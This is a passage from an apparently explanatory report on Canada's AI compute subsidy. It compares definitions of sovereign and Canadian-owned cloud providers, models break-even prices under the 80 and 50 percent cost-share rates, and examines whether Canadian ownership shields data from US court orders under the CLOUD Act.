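ISED wrote a more detailed definition earlier in 2026 for the AI Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program, which will build a national AI supercomputer. The program may provide about $890 million over seven fiscal years to build and operate it. The program's guide describes a sovereign system as "Canadian-located" and "Canadian-governed". ISED requires that data residency, operational control and decision-making authority remain in Canada.

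This definition is more flexible about who owns the equipment. The core machines must be "owned or contractually controlled by Canadian entities", and applicants may lease them if they explain how the lease meets the sovereignty requirements. A Canadian university could use machines that belong to a US company if the contract gave the university control of them and limited the company's power to cut off access.

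ISED is much more demanding about control. Canadian institutions must decide which components go into the system, who can use it and for what purposes. They also need enough technical staff to make those decisions properly. They must have audit rights, which can include confidential access to a vendor's code, so that Canadian experts can review changes to software and firmware (the low-level code that runs the hardware) before accepting them. Applicants must disclose who owns the site, including the land and buildings, and any leases or third-party interests. An Equinix lease would not necessarily disqualify a proposal, but officials could examine its terms.

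The two definitions can give opposite results. A Canadian-owned startup that installs whatever its US software supplier sends, with no right to inspect it, could pass the fund's reported tests but fail the supercomputer program's. A cloud owned by a US company but controlled by a Canadian university under contract would fail the fund's ownership test but might qualify under the supercomputer program.

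The difference arises partly because only Canadian non-profit organisations, colleges and universities, or consortia led by one of them, can apply to build the supercomputer. They have no shareholders, so ISED had little need for a share ownership test. ISED is also choosing who will build one very large system and can negotiate over audit rights and leases. The fund supports many separate purchases, some as small as $100,000, and officials could not review the firmware procedures behind each one, so it relies on ownership, a cruder measure of control that is easier to check.

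The supercomputer guide may still help predict how ISED will interpret the terms that the fund leaves undefined. ISED uses "decision-making authority" in both programs, and the supercomputer guide ties the phrase to choices about components, users and uses. If officials applied that meaning to the fund, a Canadian cloud provider would have to show that its own people make those choices, rather than a foreign investor or supplier. Officials are not required to do this, because the fund's definition applies only to the fund.

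### The Canadian Shield Institute's definition

In *Canadian Dupes*, the Institute defines a Canadian company as a firm that has its headquarters in Canada and is not majority-controlled by a foreign parent or government. It proposes the definition for public funding, procurement and industrial policy in general, so the definition includes no test for the location of data or machines, and a Canadian company that rented out servers in Virginia could pass.

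The paper responds mainly to looser federal rules. The Buy Canadian Policy, which governs federal purchasing, gives a 10 percent price advantage to bidders that are incorporated and do business in Canada. The Institute points out that Microsoft Canada would qualify. The fund's new tests are strict by comparison.

For most of the providers in the table, the Institute's definition and the fund's tests give the same result. Microsoft Canada and OVHcloud's Canadian arm fail both because they have foreign parents, and Bell and TELUS should pass both. The results can differ for companies like the listed one in Vancouver, whose foreign shareholders are scattered. It passes the Institute's definition, which excludes only companies controlled by a foreign parent or government, but it may fail ISED's test, which requires Canadian ownership.

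The chip designer Tenstorrent shows what the headquarters test adds to the control test. It began in Toronto and still employs engineers in Canada, but it moved its headquarters to Silicon Valley a few years ago. By November 2026 it was lobbying the federal government for support. The Institute concluded in *Budget 2026 says “sovereign” 114 times* (2026) that "as far as we can tell" no foreign parent holds a majority of the company. Tenstorrent therefore passes the control test, but the Institute still counts it as foreign because of where it is headquartered.

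Without the headquarters test, Tenstorrent would count as Canadian under the Institute's definition even though its leadership has left the country. The Institute worries that any company in the world could then qualify for funding by pointing to a few Canadian staff or a Canadian past. One weakness of the test is that a company could keep a small head office in Toronto while its senior executives worked in California, and the one-sentence definition does not specify which place counts. The Institute calls the definition a deliberately simple starting point.

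Tenstorrent would probably also fail the fund's tests if it offered compute to Canadian startups, though its lobbying is not an application to the fund. According to the published summaries, ISED has no separate headquarters test, but its requirement that decision-making authority be in Canada would have much the same effect on a company run from California. Ownership could be a second obstacle, since Tenstorrent's investors have included Samsung and Hyundai as well as Canadian institutions. If the company moved its headquarters and executives back to Toronto, it would meet the Institute's definition, as long as no foreign parent had taken control by then. ISED would still have to decide whether a company with investors in several countries has "ultimate Canadian ownership".

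## How much cheaper does the higher rate make a Canadian-owned cloud?

If a Canadian-owned cloud and a hyperscaler charge the same price, the Canadian-owned cloud costs a company 60 percent less after the subsidy, because the company pays 20 cents of each eligible dollar there and 50 cents at a foreign-owned subsidiary. The advantage is smaller for large projects and for companies that must rebuild software to move, and providers may take part of it by raising their prices.

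In the first phase, a company paid about 33 cents for each dollar of computing, whichever kind of provider it used. It now pays 20 cents at a Canadian-owned cloud and about 50 cents at a hyperscaler's Canadian data centre.

### The break-even price

A Canadian-owned provider can charge up to 2.5 times as much as a foreign-owned subsidiary before its customer pays more. Suppose a hyperscaler charges an illustrative price of $4 for an hour on one GPU, of which the company pays $2 after the subsidy. If a Canadian-owned provider charged $10 for the same hour, the company would also pay $2, because its share would be 20 percent.

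The first-phase rules gave machines in Canada a similar but smaller advantage. Because ISED covered two-thirds of the cost in Canada and half the cost abroad, a data centre in Montréal could charge up to 1.5 times as much as one in Virginia without costing the buyer more.

The 2.5 figure holds only if the company gets the full 80 percent, and both rates are maximums. If ISED offered 70 percent for work with a sovereign provider and 50 percent for work with a subsidiary, the company's own share of the sovereign provider's bill would rise by half, from 20 cents on the dollar to 30, so the break-even price would fall to about 1.7 times the subsidiary's.

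The margin nearly disappears if the company must repay the money, because the higher rate then only gives it a larger loan. On a $1 million bill, the extra loan is $300,000. If ISED charges no interest and the company would otherwise borrow at 10 percent, the extra loan saves it about $30,000 a year in interest, or 3 percent of the bill.

### The $5 million ceiling

The margin is also smaller for large projects, because the fund counts no more than $5 million of a project's eligible costs. The calculations below assume that the company pays anything above that limit itself.

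Let W be the cost of the whole project at a foreign-owned subsidiary, in millions of dollars. A project can last several years, so W is usually larger than the yearly bill.

- **W up to 2:** the break-even price is 2.5 times the subsidiary's. At that price, a $2 million project would cost $5 million at the sovereign provider, which is exactly the ceiling.
- **W between 2 and 5:** the break-even ratio is 0.5 + 4/W. At the break-even price the sovereign provider's bill is above the ceiling, so the fund pays $4 million and the company pays the rest. With a subsidiary, the fund would still pay half of the whole bill.
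- **W above 5:** the break-even ratio is 1 + 1.5/W. The fund pays its maximum either way, $4 million or $2.5 million, so the sovereign provider's whole advantage is the $1.5 million difference.

| Project cost at the subsidiary | Company pays at the subsidiary | Company pays at a sovereign provider, same price | Saving | Break-even price ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $600,000 | $300,000 | $120,000 | $180,000 | 2.5 |
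| $2 million | $1 million | $400,000 | $600,000 | 2.5 |
| $3 million | $1.5 million | $600,000 | $900,000 | 1.83 |
| $5 million | $2.5 million | $1 million | $1.5 million | 1.3 |
| $8 million | $5.5 million | $4 million | $1.5 million | 1.19 |

The first-phase awards roughly show where real projects fall in this range. If the fund paid two-thirds of each project, the average award of about $1.3 million implies eligible costs of about $2 million, where the margin starts to shrink. The largest awards, $2.9 million or more according to the ProposalForge listing, imply eligible costs of at least $4.35 million. At that size, a sovereign provider could charge at most about 42 percent more than a hyperscaler.

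### A small project and a large one

A company that fine-tunes a model to transcribe medical appointments might spend $600,000 over two years at a hyperscaler's Canadian data centre. The fund and the company would each pay $300,000. If a Canadian-owned cloud charged 25 percent more, the bill would be $750,000, of which the fund would pay $600,000 and the company $150,000. Choosing the Canadian-owned cloud would therefore halve the company's cost and double the fund's.

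The Canadian-owned cloud could charge up to $1.5 million before the hyperscaler became cheaper for the company. At that price, the fund would pay $1.2 million towards work it could have supported for $300,000.

The same 25 percent price difference gives the opposite result for a drug discovery company with $8 million of work. At the hyperscaler, the fund would pay $2.5 million and the company $5.5 million. The Canadian-owned cloud would bill $10 million, with the fund paying $4 million and the company $6 million. Moving would cost the company an extra $500,000. It would save money by moving only if the Canadian-owned cloud billed less than $9.5 million.

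The large company could pay less by moving only part of its work, because ISED's first-phase rules let a company apply with only part of its compute bill. It could spend $5 million at the Canadian-owned cloud on work that would cost $4 million at the hyperscaler, and pay $1 million of the $5 million itself. It would pay the hyperscaler the full $4 million for the rest of its work. Its total cost would be $5 million, which is $500,000 less than if it had kept all its work at the hyperscaler.

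For any project above $5 million, splitting the work this way raises the break-even ratio to about 1.43. Large applicants therefore have good reason to give a Canadian-owned cloud just enough work to reach the ceiling.

### Hourly prices

To use these ratios, a company must know what both providers charge. Neither ISED nor the press coverage of the November rule compares hourly prices at Canadian-owned clouds with those in the hyperscalers' Canadian regions, so it is unclear how many applicants would find a Canadian-owned cloud cheaper after the subsidy. For small projects, though, a Canadian-owned cloud would have to charge far more than a hyperscaler to remain more expensive after the subsidy.

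A fair comparison uses prices for the same chip, in Canada, on the same date and for the same length of contract. Even then, one provider may rent out single GPUs while another offers servers of eight with fast links between them, which matter for training a large model but add little for many smaller jobs. Some providers also include storage in the hourly price. The prices need to be in the same currency too. At an exchange rate of 1.40, a GPU offered at US$3.00 an hour costs C$4.20, more than one offered at C$4.00.

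Old list prices are a poor guide to which cloud is cheaper. In June 2025 Amazon cut the on-demand price of its servers with Nvidia H100 chips by about 44 percent. A Canadian-owned cloud that had matched Amazon's old price and kept it would then have charged about 1.8 times as much as Amazon. Under the current cost-share rates, that cloud would still be cheaper for a $600,000 project but not for one above roughly $3.1 million.

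Canadian-owned clouds could be cheaper or more expensive than the hyperscalers. Specialised GPU clouds in the United States have often undercut the hyperscalers' list prices for the same chips, partly because they sell fewer other services. A small Canadian provider may have the same advantage, but it buys fewer chips and probably borrows at higher rates. Large customers also negotiate discounts, so a company may not pay either provider's list price.

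If Canadian-owned clouds were already cheaper per hour, many companies could have saved money by moving before November 2026. Those that stayed with a hyperscaler presumably had reasons other than the hourly price, and a higher subsidy does not remove them.

### The cost of moving

A company that moves to a Canadian-owned cloud pays most of the moving costs itself, because the fund covers charges from compute providers but not the salaries of the engineers who do the work. At the 80 percent rate, the company pays 20 cents of each dollar the provider charges, so a dollar of uncovered moving costs is as expensive for the company as five dollars on the provider's bill.

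For the medical transcription company, the move might take two engineers three months, which would cost $90,000 if each engineer costs $180,000 a year. Paying both providers for a month would add $25,000, and transferring data might add $5,000. If both providers charged the same price, the $120,000 total would reduce the company's saving from $180,000 to $60,000. The break-even price would fall from 2.5 times the hyperscaler's price to 1.5 times.

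The engineers' workload depends on what the company uses. Training code written in a common framework such as PyTorch for Nvidia chips usually needs only modest changes. Code written for Google's or Amazon's own AI chips needs more. The hardest part to move is often the rest of the product, such as a database or login system that the hyperscaler runs.

A Canadian-owned cloud may not sell an equivalent service, and the transcription company would then have to run one itself. If that took half of one engineer's time, it would cost $90,000 a year. The company spends $300,000 a year on compute, so at equal prices the higher rate saves it $90,000 a year, and the cost of running the service would cancel that saving.

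Data transfer fees matter less than people tend to think. At nine US cents per gigabyte, a typical list price, a company would pay US$9,000 to move 100 terabytes. Since 2024, all three large hyperscalers have also offered to waive the fee for customers who leave, though the conditions vary. A company that keeps its records with a hyperscaler and trains its models elsewhere may have to pay repeatedly, but copying 20 terabytes a month would cost only US$1,800 a month.

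Startup credits can matter more. Hyperscalers give young companies credits for cloud services, hoping to keep them as paying customers. In 2025 Google advertised up to US$350,000 in credits over two years for AI startups. ISED reimburses only costs that a company has paid, so credits reduce both the company's cloud bill and the amount it can claim.

With $360,000 in credits, the transcription company would pay the hyperscaler $240,000 and recover half, for a net cost of $120,000, the same as at a Canadian-owned cloud with the same prices and no credits. Credits that cover 60 percent of the bill therefore cancel the advantage of the higher rate. Credits can most easily cover that share on small projects, where the price margin is otherwise widest. But credits expire, and some companies old enough to qualify for the fund will have used theirs.

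A higher price also ties up more cash, because the company pays its provider first and claims later. If the transcription company waited four months for repayment, it would have $100,000 outstanding at the hyperscaler's prices and $200,000 at a provider that charged twice as much, even though its final cost would be lower with the second provider.

A company can lose its savings after the subsidy ends. Suppose it spends $200,000 a year at hyperscaler prices and moves to a cloud that charges 1.5 times as much. Over three subsidised years it pays $180,000 instead of $300,000 with the hyperscaler, saving $120,000. After that it pays an extra $100,000 a year, which uses up the saving in about 14 months unless the company negotiates a lower price or pays to move again.

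The higher rate is therefore worth most to companies that already use a Canadian-owned cloud or have not yet built their product on another cloud. Companies that can separate their training work from the rest of their business may also gain.

### Who keeps the subsidy?

The fund pays the customer, but the provider can collect part of the benefit by charging more. How much it collects depends mainly on whether providers have spare machines. If several Canadian-owned clouds have idle GPUs, competition for the customers the subsidy brings keeps prices down. If every GPU is already busy, the subsidy can't add more quickly, so more customers compete for the same machines and the price rises.

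Supply appeared tight shortly before the announcement. "Almost nobody has capacity available at any price," Ali Asaria of the AI company Transformer Lab said in a report by Josh Scott for BetaKit. Providers can raise prices when supply is that tight.

The table shows who would gain, at different prices, if a company moved to a Canadian-owned cloud from a hyperscaler that charges $4 per GPU-hour. At the hyperscaler, the fund and the company each pay $2. The last two columns split the extra public money between the company, which pays less than before, and the Canadian-owned cloud, which charges more than $4.

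| Canadian-owned cloud's price | Fund pays | Company pays | Extra public cost | Gain to company | Gain to provider from the higher price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $3.20 | $0.80 | $1.20 | $1.20 | $0 |
| $5 | $4.00 | $1.00 | $2.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| $7 | $5.60 | $1.40 | $3.60 | $0.60 | $3.00 |
| $10 | $8.00 | $2.00 | $6.00 | $0 | $6.00 |

At equal prices, the company keeps all the extra money. At $5 an hour, the company and the provider split it evenly, and at $10 the provider gets all of it. The provider's gain may not be profit, because its costs may be higher than the hyperscaler's.

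Customers have less reason than usual to resist a price increase. When a provider raises its price by a dollar, a company with an 80 percent contribution pays only 20 cents of it, as long as its bill stays under the ceiling. The company may not find a long negotiation worthwhile.

Unsubsidised customers limit how far prices can rise. A bank or university that pays its whole bill would leave a cloud that charged 2.5 times the hyperscaler's price, so a provider that needs such customers cannot raise its list prices that far. It could still privately quote a higher price to a company it knows has an award.

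ISED has some power to prevent this. Under the 2025 guide, eligible costs must be "necessary" to the project, and applicants submit quotes or invoices that officials could compare. However, the guide's cost rules set no maximum hourly price. They bar a company from claiming for compute that it or its subsidiary provides, but they do not mention a parent or sister company. A cloud provider that owned a startup could therefore try to charge it a high price and have the fund cover 80 percent, unless ISED objected when it reviewed the application or the claim.

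Even at a higher price, the subsidy may let a small company buy computing that it otherwise could not. Scott reported that companies building data centres can choose among buyers, and an established company with good credit is safer for them than a startup. At $6 an hour, a startup with an 80 percent contribution would pay $1.20 and could outbid a larger unsubsidised company willing to pay $5. The startup would get the machine, and the provider would keep much of the subsidy. The provider would still carry the risk that the startup fails, since the fund repays the customer after the invoice and does not guarantee the provider's income.

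Higher prices may also encourage providers to add machines, which is one of the government's aims. That would help customers only once the machines were running. A provider with spare space and power might install more GPUs within months, but a new data centre could take years, and much of the money may be spent by then.

Companies in the first phase submit supporting documents with their claims, so ISED should be able to see what they paid and whether providers charged them more than other customers. It has not published those prices. Research on other subsidies suggests that higher prices for subsidized customers are a reasonable concern. Economists found that landlords in France and Britain captured a large part of housing benefits through higher rents. Housing is an imperfect comparison, because a cloud provider can usually add servers faster than a city can add homes.

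The UK Sovereign AI Fund, a £500 million public venture fund, offers startups up to one million GPU-hours as well as investment. At $4 an hour, one million hours would be worth $4 million, the same as the largest contribution at Canada's 80 percent rate. Because the British startup receives a fixed number of hours, it is protected from a price increase, and the government must find the machines or pay the higher price. A Canadian company has to find the machines itself and shares any price increase with Canada's fund.

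### How far the remaining money goes

The uncommitted $882 million would support about $1.1 billion of compute at the 80 percent rate, $1.76 billion at the 50 percent rate, or about $1.43 billion if the money were split evenly between the two rates.

Those totals measure spending, and how much computing it buys depends on the price. For the same public money to support as much computing at the 80 percent rate as at the 50 percent rate, Canadian-owned clouds would have to charge 37.5 percent less than the hyperscalers. If they charged 25 percent more, the $1.1 billion would buy as much computing as $882 million buys from a hyperscaler. This is half of what the same public money would support at the 50 percent rate.

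The choice of provider also affects how many companies the fund can help. If the average project again has eligible costs of about $2 million, the remaining money would cover about 550 projects at the 80 percent rate and 880 at the 50 percent rate. If every applicant claimed the maximum with a sovereign provider, the money would cover only 220.

Even if the fund spent everything at the higher rate, it would pay for a modest share of the national market. Spread over three years, roughly the time left before the end date Faisal reported, $1.1 billion would rent about 10,500 GPUs around the clock at $4 an hour each. If each GPU needs about two kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, the GPUs would use around 21 megawatts. Scott cited a Boston Consulting Group estimate that Canada has 300 megawatts of AI data centre capacity, so the fund's customers would use about 7 percent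 of it.

The fund's recipients probably need too little computing to raise the price of AI computing across the country. But they can claim 80 percent only on Canadian-owned providers' machines, many of which may already be rented. If Canadian-owned clouds had 30 megawatts available to small customers, for example, the recipients would need about two-thirds of it. ISED also announces awards in batches, so dozens of companies could be looking for the same machines at once.

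## Does Canadian ownership keep data out of reach of foreign courts?

Canadian ownership does not by itself keep data out of reach of foreign courts. A US court can order a cloud provider to hand over data stored in Canada if the court has jurisdiction over the provider and the provider controls the data, regardless of who owns the provider. Canadian ownership does rule out one common situation, in which a US court orders a US parent company to produce data held by its Canadian subsidiary. But a Canadian-owned provider that does business in the United States can receive an order itself.

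This matters especially for the current health call, because applicants may want to train models on patient records.

### Geist's argument

Five days after the November announcement, Michael Geist compared ISED's definition of a sovereign provider with the standard the federal government sets for its own data. He took that standard from Shared Services Canada, the agency that runs computer systems for federal departments. In Shared Services Canada's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister Joël Lightbound, digital sovereignty has three branches:

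- **Technological sovereignty:** the ability to make independent decisions about technology without depending too much on monopolies or foreign-controlled vendors.
- **Operational sovereignty:** control over how digital services run, without reliance on foreign entities or interference from them.
- **Data sovereignty:** assurance that data is handled as Canadian law requires and "remains under the jurisdiction and control of the country".

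Geist finds the fund strongest on technological and operational sovereignty. The 80 percent rate brings customers to Canadian-owned clouds, which gives the country more alternatives to foreign vendors. The requirement for Canadian decision-making authority helps keep foreign companies from interfering in daily operations, although ISED has not defined that authority.

He is more critical on data sovereignty. If a Canadian-owned company stores and processes data in Canada, the data is subject to Canadian law and Canadian courts. The fund's definition therefore arguably meets the agency's wording. But Canada's jurisdiction is not exclusive, and a US court may also claim authority over the same records.

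The disagreement is partly about what "under the jurisdiction" of Canada means. ISED's tests are enough if it means that Canadian courts have authority over the data, but not if it also means that foreign courts have none.

A digital sovereignty framework from the Treasury Board Secretariat, which sets administrative policy for federal departments, also supports the stricter reading. Geist quotes its warning that buying from a Canadian company or storing data domestically "does not guarantee data will be outside the jurisdiction of foreign courts". According to his summary, the government has full legal control only when it runs a service itself or when the provider operates entirely under Canadian jurisdiction. None of the fund's reported tests requires providers to meet this second condition.

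### How the CLOUD Act works

The US law at issue is the CLOUD Act of March 2018, which grew out of a dispute over emails stored in Ireland. In December 2013, US investigators in a drug case obtained a warrant for a suspect's Microsoft account. Microsoft handed over the emails it kept in the United States but refused to produce those on its Irish server, and an appeals court ruled in its favor in 2016. Congress passed the CLOUD Act before the Supreme Court ruled on the case.

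Section 2713 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code requires a provider to disclose customer data within its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States. It covers companies that offer communication, storage or processing services to the public, so it would ordinarily cover a cloud company that rents out GPUs.

A foreign court must first have jurisdiction over the provider, usually because the provider has an office, staff or substantial business in the country. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Publication of White Paper on the CLOUD Act*, the Act did not change which providers fall under US jurisdiction. The Act therefore did not give US courts jurisdiction over any Canadian company they could not reach before it passed.

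The provider must also control the data, but the Act does not define "control." Hemmings, Srinivasan and Swire (2020), in *Defining the Scope of "Possession, Custody, or Control" for Privacy Issues*, reviewed how US courts had used the same phrase in other areas of law. They distinguish legal control, such as a contractual right to obtain records, from day-to-day control, such as the practical ability to retrieve them. They read the cases as suggesting that a company with complete control of either kind would most likely have to produce the records.

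A Canadian company lost one of the leading cases on foreign records in the 1980s. A grand jury investigating drug trafficking subpoenaed the Miami branch of the Bank of Nova Scotia for customer records from its branches in the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands and Antigua. The bank replied that foreign law prohibited disclosure. Hemmings and colleagues recount that the trial court held the bank in contempt, and that the appeals court ruled the United States could demand the records through the Miami branch.

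Under Justice Department practice, US investigators need a warrant to obtain the contents of stored communications, so they must persuade a judge that a search will probably find evidence of a crime. Prosecutors also need written approval from the department's international office before they subpoena records held abroad, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual 279 Subpoenas*. For most Canadian startups, the most likely order under these rules would therefore concern a particular customer or user, not everything on the provider's servers.

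### Two Canadian-owned providers

Two hypothetical cloud providers both meet the fund's tests, and each stores training data in Winnipeg for a company that makes hospital software. Only one of them does business in the United States.

The cloud provider with a US business has its head office in Toronto, a data centre in Ohio and a sales office in Chicago. If a single corporation runs all of them, a US court would very probably have jurisdiction over it. The corporation controls the data in Winnipeg as fully as the data in Ohio, so it would be in much the same position as the Bank of Nova Scotia, even though its shareholders are Canadian.

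The answer is less certain if a separate subsidiary runs the US business. A subsidiary does not normally control its parent's records, so an order against the Chicago company alone might not reach the records in Winnipeg. That could change if the subsidiary's engineers can log in to the Canadian servers, because their access would give the subsidiary some day-to-day control over the records.

The court might also find that it has jurisdiction over the Canadian parent. In 1983, a US appeals court upheld a subpoena that investigators addressed to the Swiss commodities trading company Marc Rich and served on its New York subsidiary. But the company was itself under investigation for a suspected tax scheme involving that subsidiary. A cloud provider that only stored a suspect's files would have a better argument against jurisdiction.

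*The Catch-22 of Canadian Digital Sovereignty* (Geist 2025) argues that the large Canadian telecommunications companies, which include Bell and TELUS, have such deep US links that they are as vulnerable to US court orders as their Silicon Valley competitors. That vulnerability is clearest where the company holding the data also operates in the United States. Bell bought Ziply Fiber, an internet provider in the northwestern United States, in 2025, but that purchase alone does not establish that Ziply can retrieve data from Bell's Canadian AI data centres or that a US court has jurisdiction over the Bell company that runs them. Microsoft's parent company, by contrast, is a US company, so US courts clearly have jurisdiction over it.

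The other hypothetical cloud provider is in Regina, with all its staff, machines and customers in Canada and no related company abroad. A US court would have no obvious basis for jurisdiction and no US office or bank account through which to enforce an order. US investigators could still ask Canada for help under the two countries' mutual legal assistance treaty. A Canadian judge would then decide whether to order the provider to produce the data.

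Several ordinary business decisions could weaken that protection:

- The provider could start selling to US customers, which would give a court more reason to claim jurisdiction.
- It could keep backups or support records with a US company, which could receive an order for its copies.
- A Canadian company with US operations could buy the provider. The provider would still be Canadian-owned, but a US court might be able to order its new parent to retrieve the data.

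If the hospital software company sells its product in the United States, a US court could also order it to produce its own records, whichever cloud it uses.

Geist describes a "Catch-22" in which small providers may be able to avoid a US presence but lack the resources to build a strong alternative to the hyperscalers, while the companies with those resources have US ties. The fund's customers may therefore have to choose between a provider with less legal exposure and one with more machines and a larger security team.

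### Canadian courts also claim data abroad

Like the United States, Canada has sought data stored abroad. In a national security investigation, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) obtained an order for customer information linked to four internet addresses hosted by the French provider OVHcloud. heise online's *Canadian Court* dates the order to 19 April 2024. The servers were in France, Britain and Australia, and the police wanted subscriber details and metadata, not the contents of messages.

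OVHcloud's French parent argued that it did not operate in Canada and that French law prohibited it from complying with the order. France offered to speed up a request under its legal assistance treaty with Canada. An Ontario judge nevertheless upheld the order against both the parent and its Canadian subsidiary, finding that the parent had a "virtual presence" in Canada. The judge relied partly on OVHcloud's Canadian data centres and on a website that presented the group as one global business.

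The privacy lawyer David Fraser argued in privacylawyer.ca's *What digital sovereignty?* (2025) that the court had confused marketing with legal control. He said that a subsidiary does not control an affiliate's records just because it once helped police obtain data from that affiliate. He also objected to the court's use of a 2018 British Columbia ruling on Craigslist, because Craigslist had already agreed to obey a Canadian order and OVHcloud had not. Fraser understood in December 2025 that the case was under appeal, so the decision may not be final.

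Quebec's Superior Court similarly found that police could demand user data from Snapchat because the company had a "real and substantial connection" with Canada. According to McMillan's *Quebec Superior Court Orders That Corporations Must Provide Information to Police*, that connection included its services and a Toronto office. Parliament is also considering Bill C-22, which, according to Geist, would let Canadian courts authorise police to request subscriber information and transmission data directly from foreign platforms.

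Canada would find it hard to object if US courts used similar reasoning. A US judge who accepted the "virtual presence" test might claim jurisdiction over the Regina cloud once it sold services to Americans through its website, even if it had no US office. Fraser warns that foreign courts could follow Canada's example and order Canadian companies to break Canadian law.

Geist suggested in 2025 that stronger Canadian privacy law could act as a "blocking statute", which penalises companies for obeying certain foreign orders. A US court might narrow an order if compliance would expose the provider to serious penalties in Canada. But in the OVHcloud case, the Ontario judge gave little weight to the French blocking statute because France had rarely enforced it. A Canadian statute would probably need a record of actual penalties before a foreign judge gave it much weight.

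### What ownership does change

Governments' concerns about sovereignty include the risk that a provider will stop serving a customer, as well as court orders for data. In 2025 the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court reportedly lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him, though Microsoft denied suspending services to the court. A startup could survive the disclosure of one user's records more easily than the sudden loss of the servers that run its product.

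Canadian ownership reduces the risk that US action will cut off a customer's service. A hyperscaler's Canadian subsidiary depends on its parent's software and accounts, and the parent must obey US sanctions and export rules. With a Canadian-owned cloud, people in Canada would normally decide whether to cut off a customer. But a provider with a large US business might still give in to US pressure rather than risk losing that business.

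Ownership also affects which government can direct the company. Canadian law applies to Microsoft's data centres in Canada, but the Canadian government has no direct authority over the executives in Washington state who decide what their Canadian subsidiary may do. If the two governments gave conflicting instructions in a crisis, those executives would have strong reasons to follow the US government's. The owners and senior managers of the Regina cloud would be within Canada's jurisdiction.

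A Canadian-owned provider's profits go to mostly Canadian owners, who may invest them in more Canadian data centres. McIntyre reported that the Canadian Shield Institute wants narrower definitions of a Canadian company so that public money does not ultimately flow to foreign firms. The institute's research director argues more broadly in *Canada’s National Security Framework Will Live or Die* (da Mota, 2026) that a country cannot be autonomous if it neither owns nor controls the digital systems it depends on.

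Ottawa earlier committed up to $240 million to the Toronto AI developer Cohere through a separate program with no ownership test. Shannon (2026), in *Canada's AI data centre push isn't about sovereignty*, a post on a site that campaigns against an Alberta data centre project, reports that the money pays for compute at an Ontario data centre built by the US company CoreWeave. Under its new rules, the fund could cover at most 50 percent of a customer's computing costs at that data centre.

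The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, disputes that ownership makes systems safer. Its paper *From Sovereignty to Control* (2026) argues that security depends on control that customers can enforce, and that security and industrial policy are different problems. That distinction is also a partial defence of the fund, because a rule meant to bring business to Canadian-owned clouds can reasonably test ownership, even though ownership is a poor guide to what a foreign court can demand.

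ISED's definition applies only to this subsidy, so it is not a general standard for sensitive data. A supplier's eligibility for the 80 percent rate does not prove that a hospital's records are beyond the reach of foreign courts.

### Encryption keys and tests of foreign exposure

A customer can limit what a foreign order exposes by encrypting its data and keeping the keys. If the Toronto cloud received a US order for the hospital software company's files, it could hand over only scrambled text. But some clouds let customers "manage" keys that stay in the provider's own system, and a court might order the provider to use them.

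Bradshaw (2026), in *Compelled Access Does Not Care Where Your Data Lives*, writes that custody of the keys determines who can read the data but does not change who must produce it. The provider would still have to hand over the encrypted files, along with account details, invoices, login times and other records it creates itself, which the customer cannot encrypt. Investigators could also seek the keys from the customer, if a court has jurisdiction over the customer.

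Encryption protects data less completely during AI work than in storage, because chips ordinarily have to decrypt data before training a model on it. While the job runs, someone with enough access to the server may be able to copy the data from memory. Some newer processors and GPUs offer "confidential computing", which keeps data encrypted or isolated from the provider during processing. The customer releases its key only after the hardware proves that it is running approved software. This reduces the need to trust the cloud provider, but the customer must still trust the chip maker, which is usually a US company.

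ISED could instead test exposure to foreign courts directly. It could ask on a form whether the provider or any related company has offices, staff or substantial sales abroad, who can log in to the Canadian machines, and which foreign suppliers hold copies of customer data. The answers would distinguish the Toronto cloud from the Regina one, and the reported ownership and location tests do not.

According to Info-Tech Research Group's *Digital Sovereignty*, at least one federal definition apparently requires that a Canadian cloud vendor not be subject to foreign laws that could compel access to data, even through a parent company. If ISED applied that condition to the fund, it could disqualify Bell and TELUS and leave applicants with mostly small providers. The condition would also be hard to check, since a provider's exposure to foreign laws can change when it opens a foreign office or gains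 a large foreign customer.

As a compromise, the fund could require the strictest protection only for the most sensitive work. The European Union's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act has four sovereignty tiers, with stricter ownership and location requirements for more sensitive infrastructure, according to Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying*. ITIF would reserve the tightest controls for defence, intelligence and classified systems and make encryption, access controls and audit rights standard in government contracts. Under a tiered version of the fund, a company training AI on identifiable patient records might have to use a provider with no US operations, while one that analyses crop photographs could use any Canadian-owned cloud.

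Disclosure would be easier still. Bradshaw notes that since September 2025, EU law has required cloud providers to publish, for each service, some information about who can compel them to hand over data. ISED could ask sovereign providers for a similar statement without excluding any of them, and customers could decide how much the risk mattered.

### US chips, software and models

Even the Regina cloud would almost certainly depend on US technology. Most AI companies train their models on Nvidia chips and write their code for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. If the United States restricted exports, chips the provider already owned in Regina would keep working, but it could not easily expand or replace failed machines, and it might lose access to software updates and security fixes.

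The software that manages a data centre can create a more immediate dependence on foreign companies. S&P Global's *Compute sovereignty* points to the control plane, which starts, stops and configures machines. A foreign company that operates it remotely may be able to shut down servers that Canadians own. A provider can lower the risk by running the control software itself and checking updates before installing them.

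Almost no country could replace every foreign supplier. Brookings (2026) recommends "managed interdependence", which means mapping where a country depends on others, using several suppliers and making it easier to switch between them. For a Canadian cloud, that might mean buying some chips from Nvidia's competitors and helping customers adapt their code. Most of those competitors are also American, so this would protect the cloud better against a shortage or a commercial dispute than against a US export ban.

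Foreign AI models add another form of dependence. A Canadian startup that downloads a model can keep running it on a Canadian-owned cloud even if relations with the developer's country worsen. But developers offer many leading models only as online services, and the startup could lose access to those. Geist has warned that Canada could be locked out of the most capable foreign models, which he considers an overlooked threat to its sovereignty.

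Using such a model can also undo the data protection a Canadian cloud provides. Suppose the hospital software company stores its records in Regina but sends each doctor's note to a US company's online model for a summary. A US court could then order the US company to produce any copy of the note it keeps. The software company could still qualify for the 80 percent rate on its Regina bill, because the fund's reported tests apply to the company that supplies the compute, not to every service its customer's product uses.

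## How have Canadian companies responded, and can Canadian-owned clouds meet the demand?

Canadian companies appear to have said little in public about the new rates. The clearest support has come from a think tank, the Canadian Shield Institute. Canadian-owned clouds can probably supply the first health projects, but it is uncertain whether they can supply every company the fund could support. No public count separates their AI capacity from that of foreign companies in Canada, and most of the capacity they have announced has not been built yet.

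### Responses to the rule

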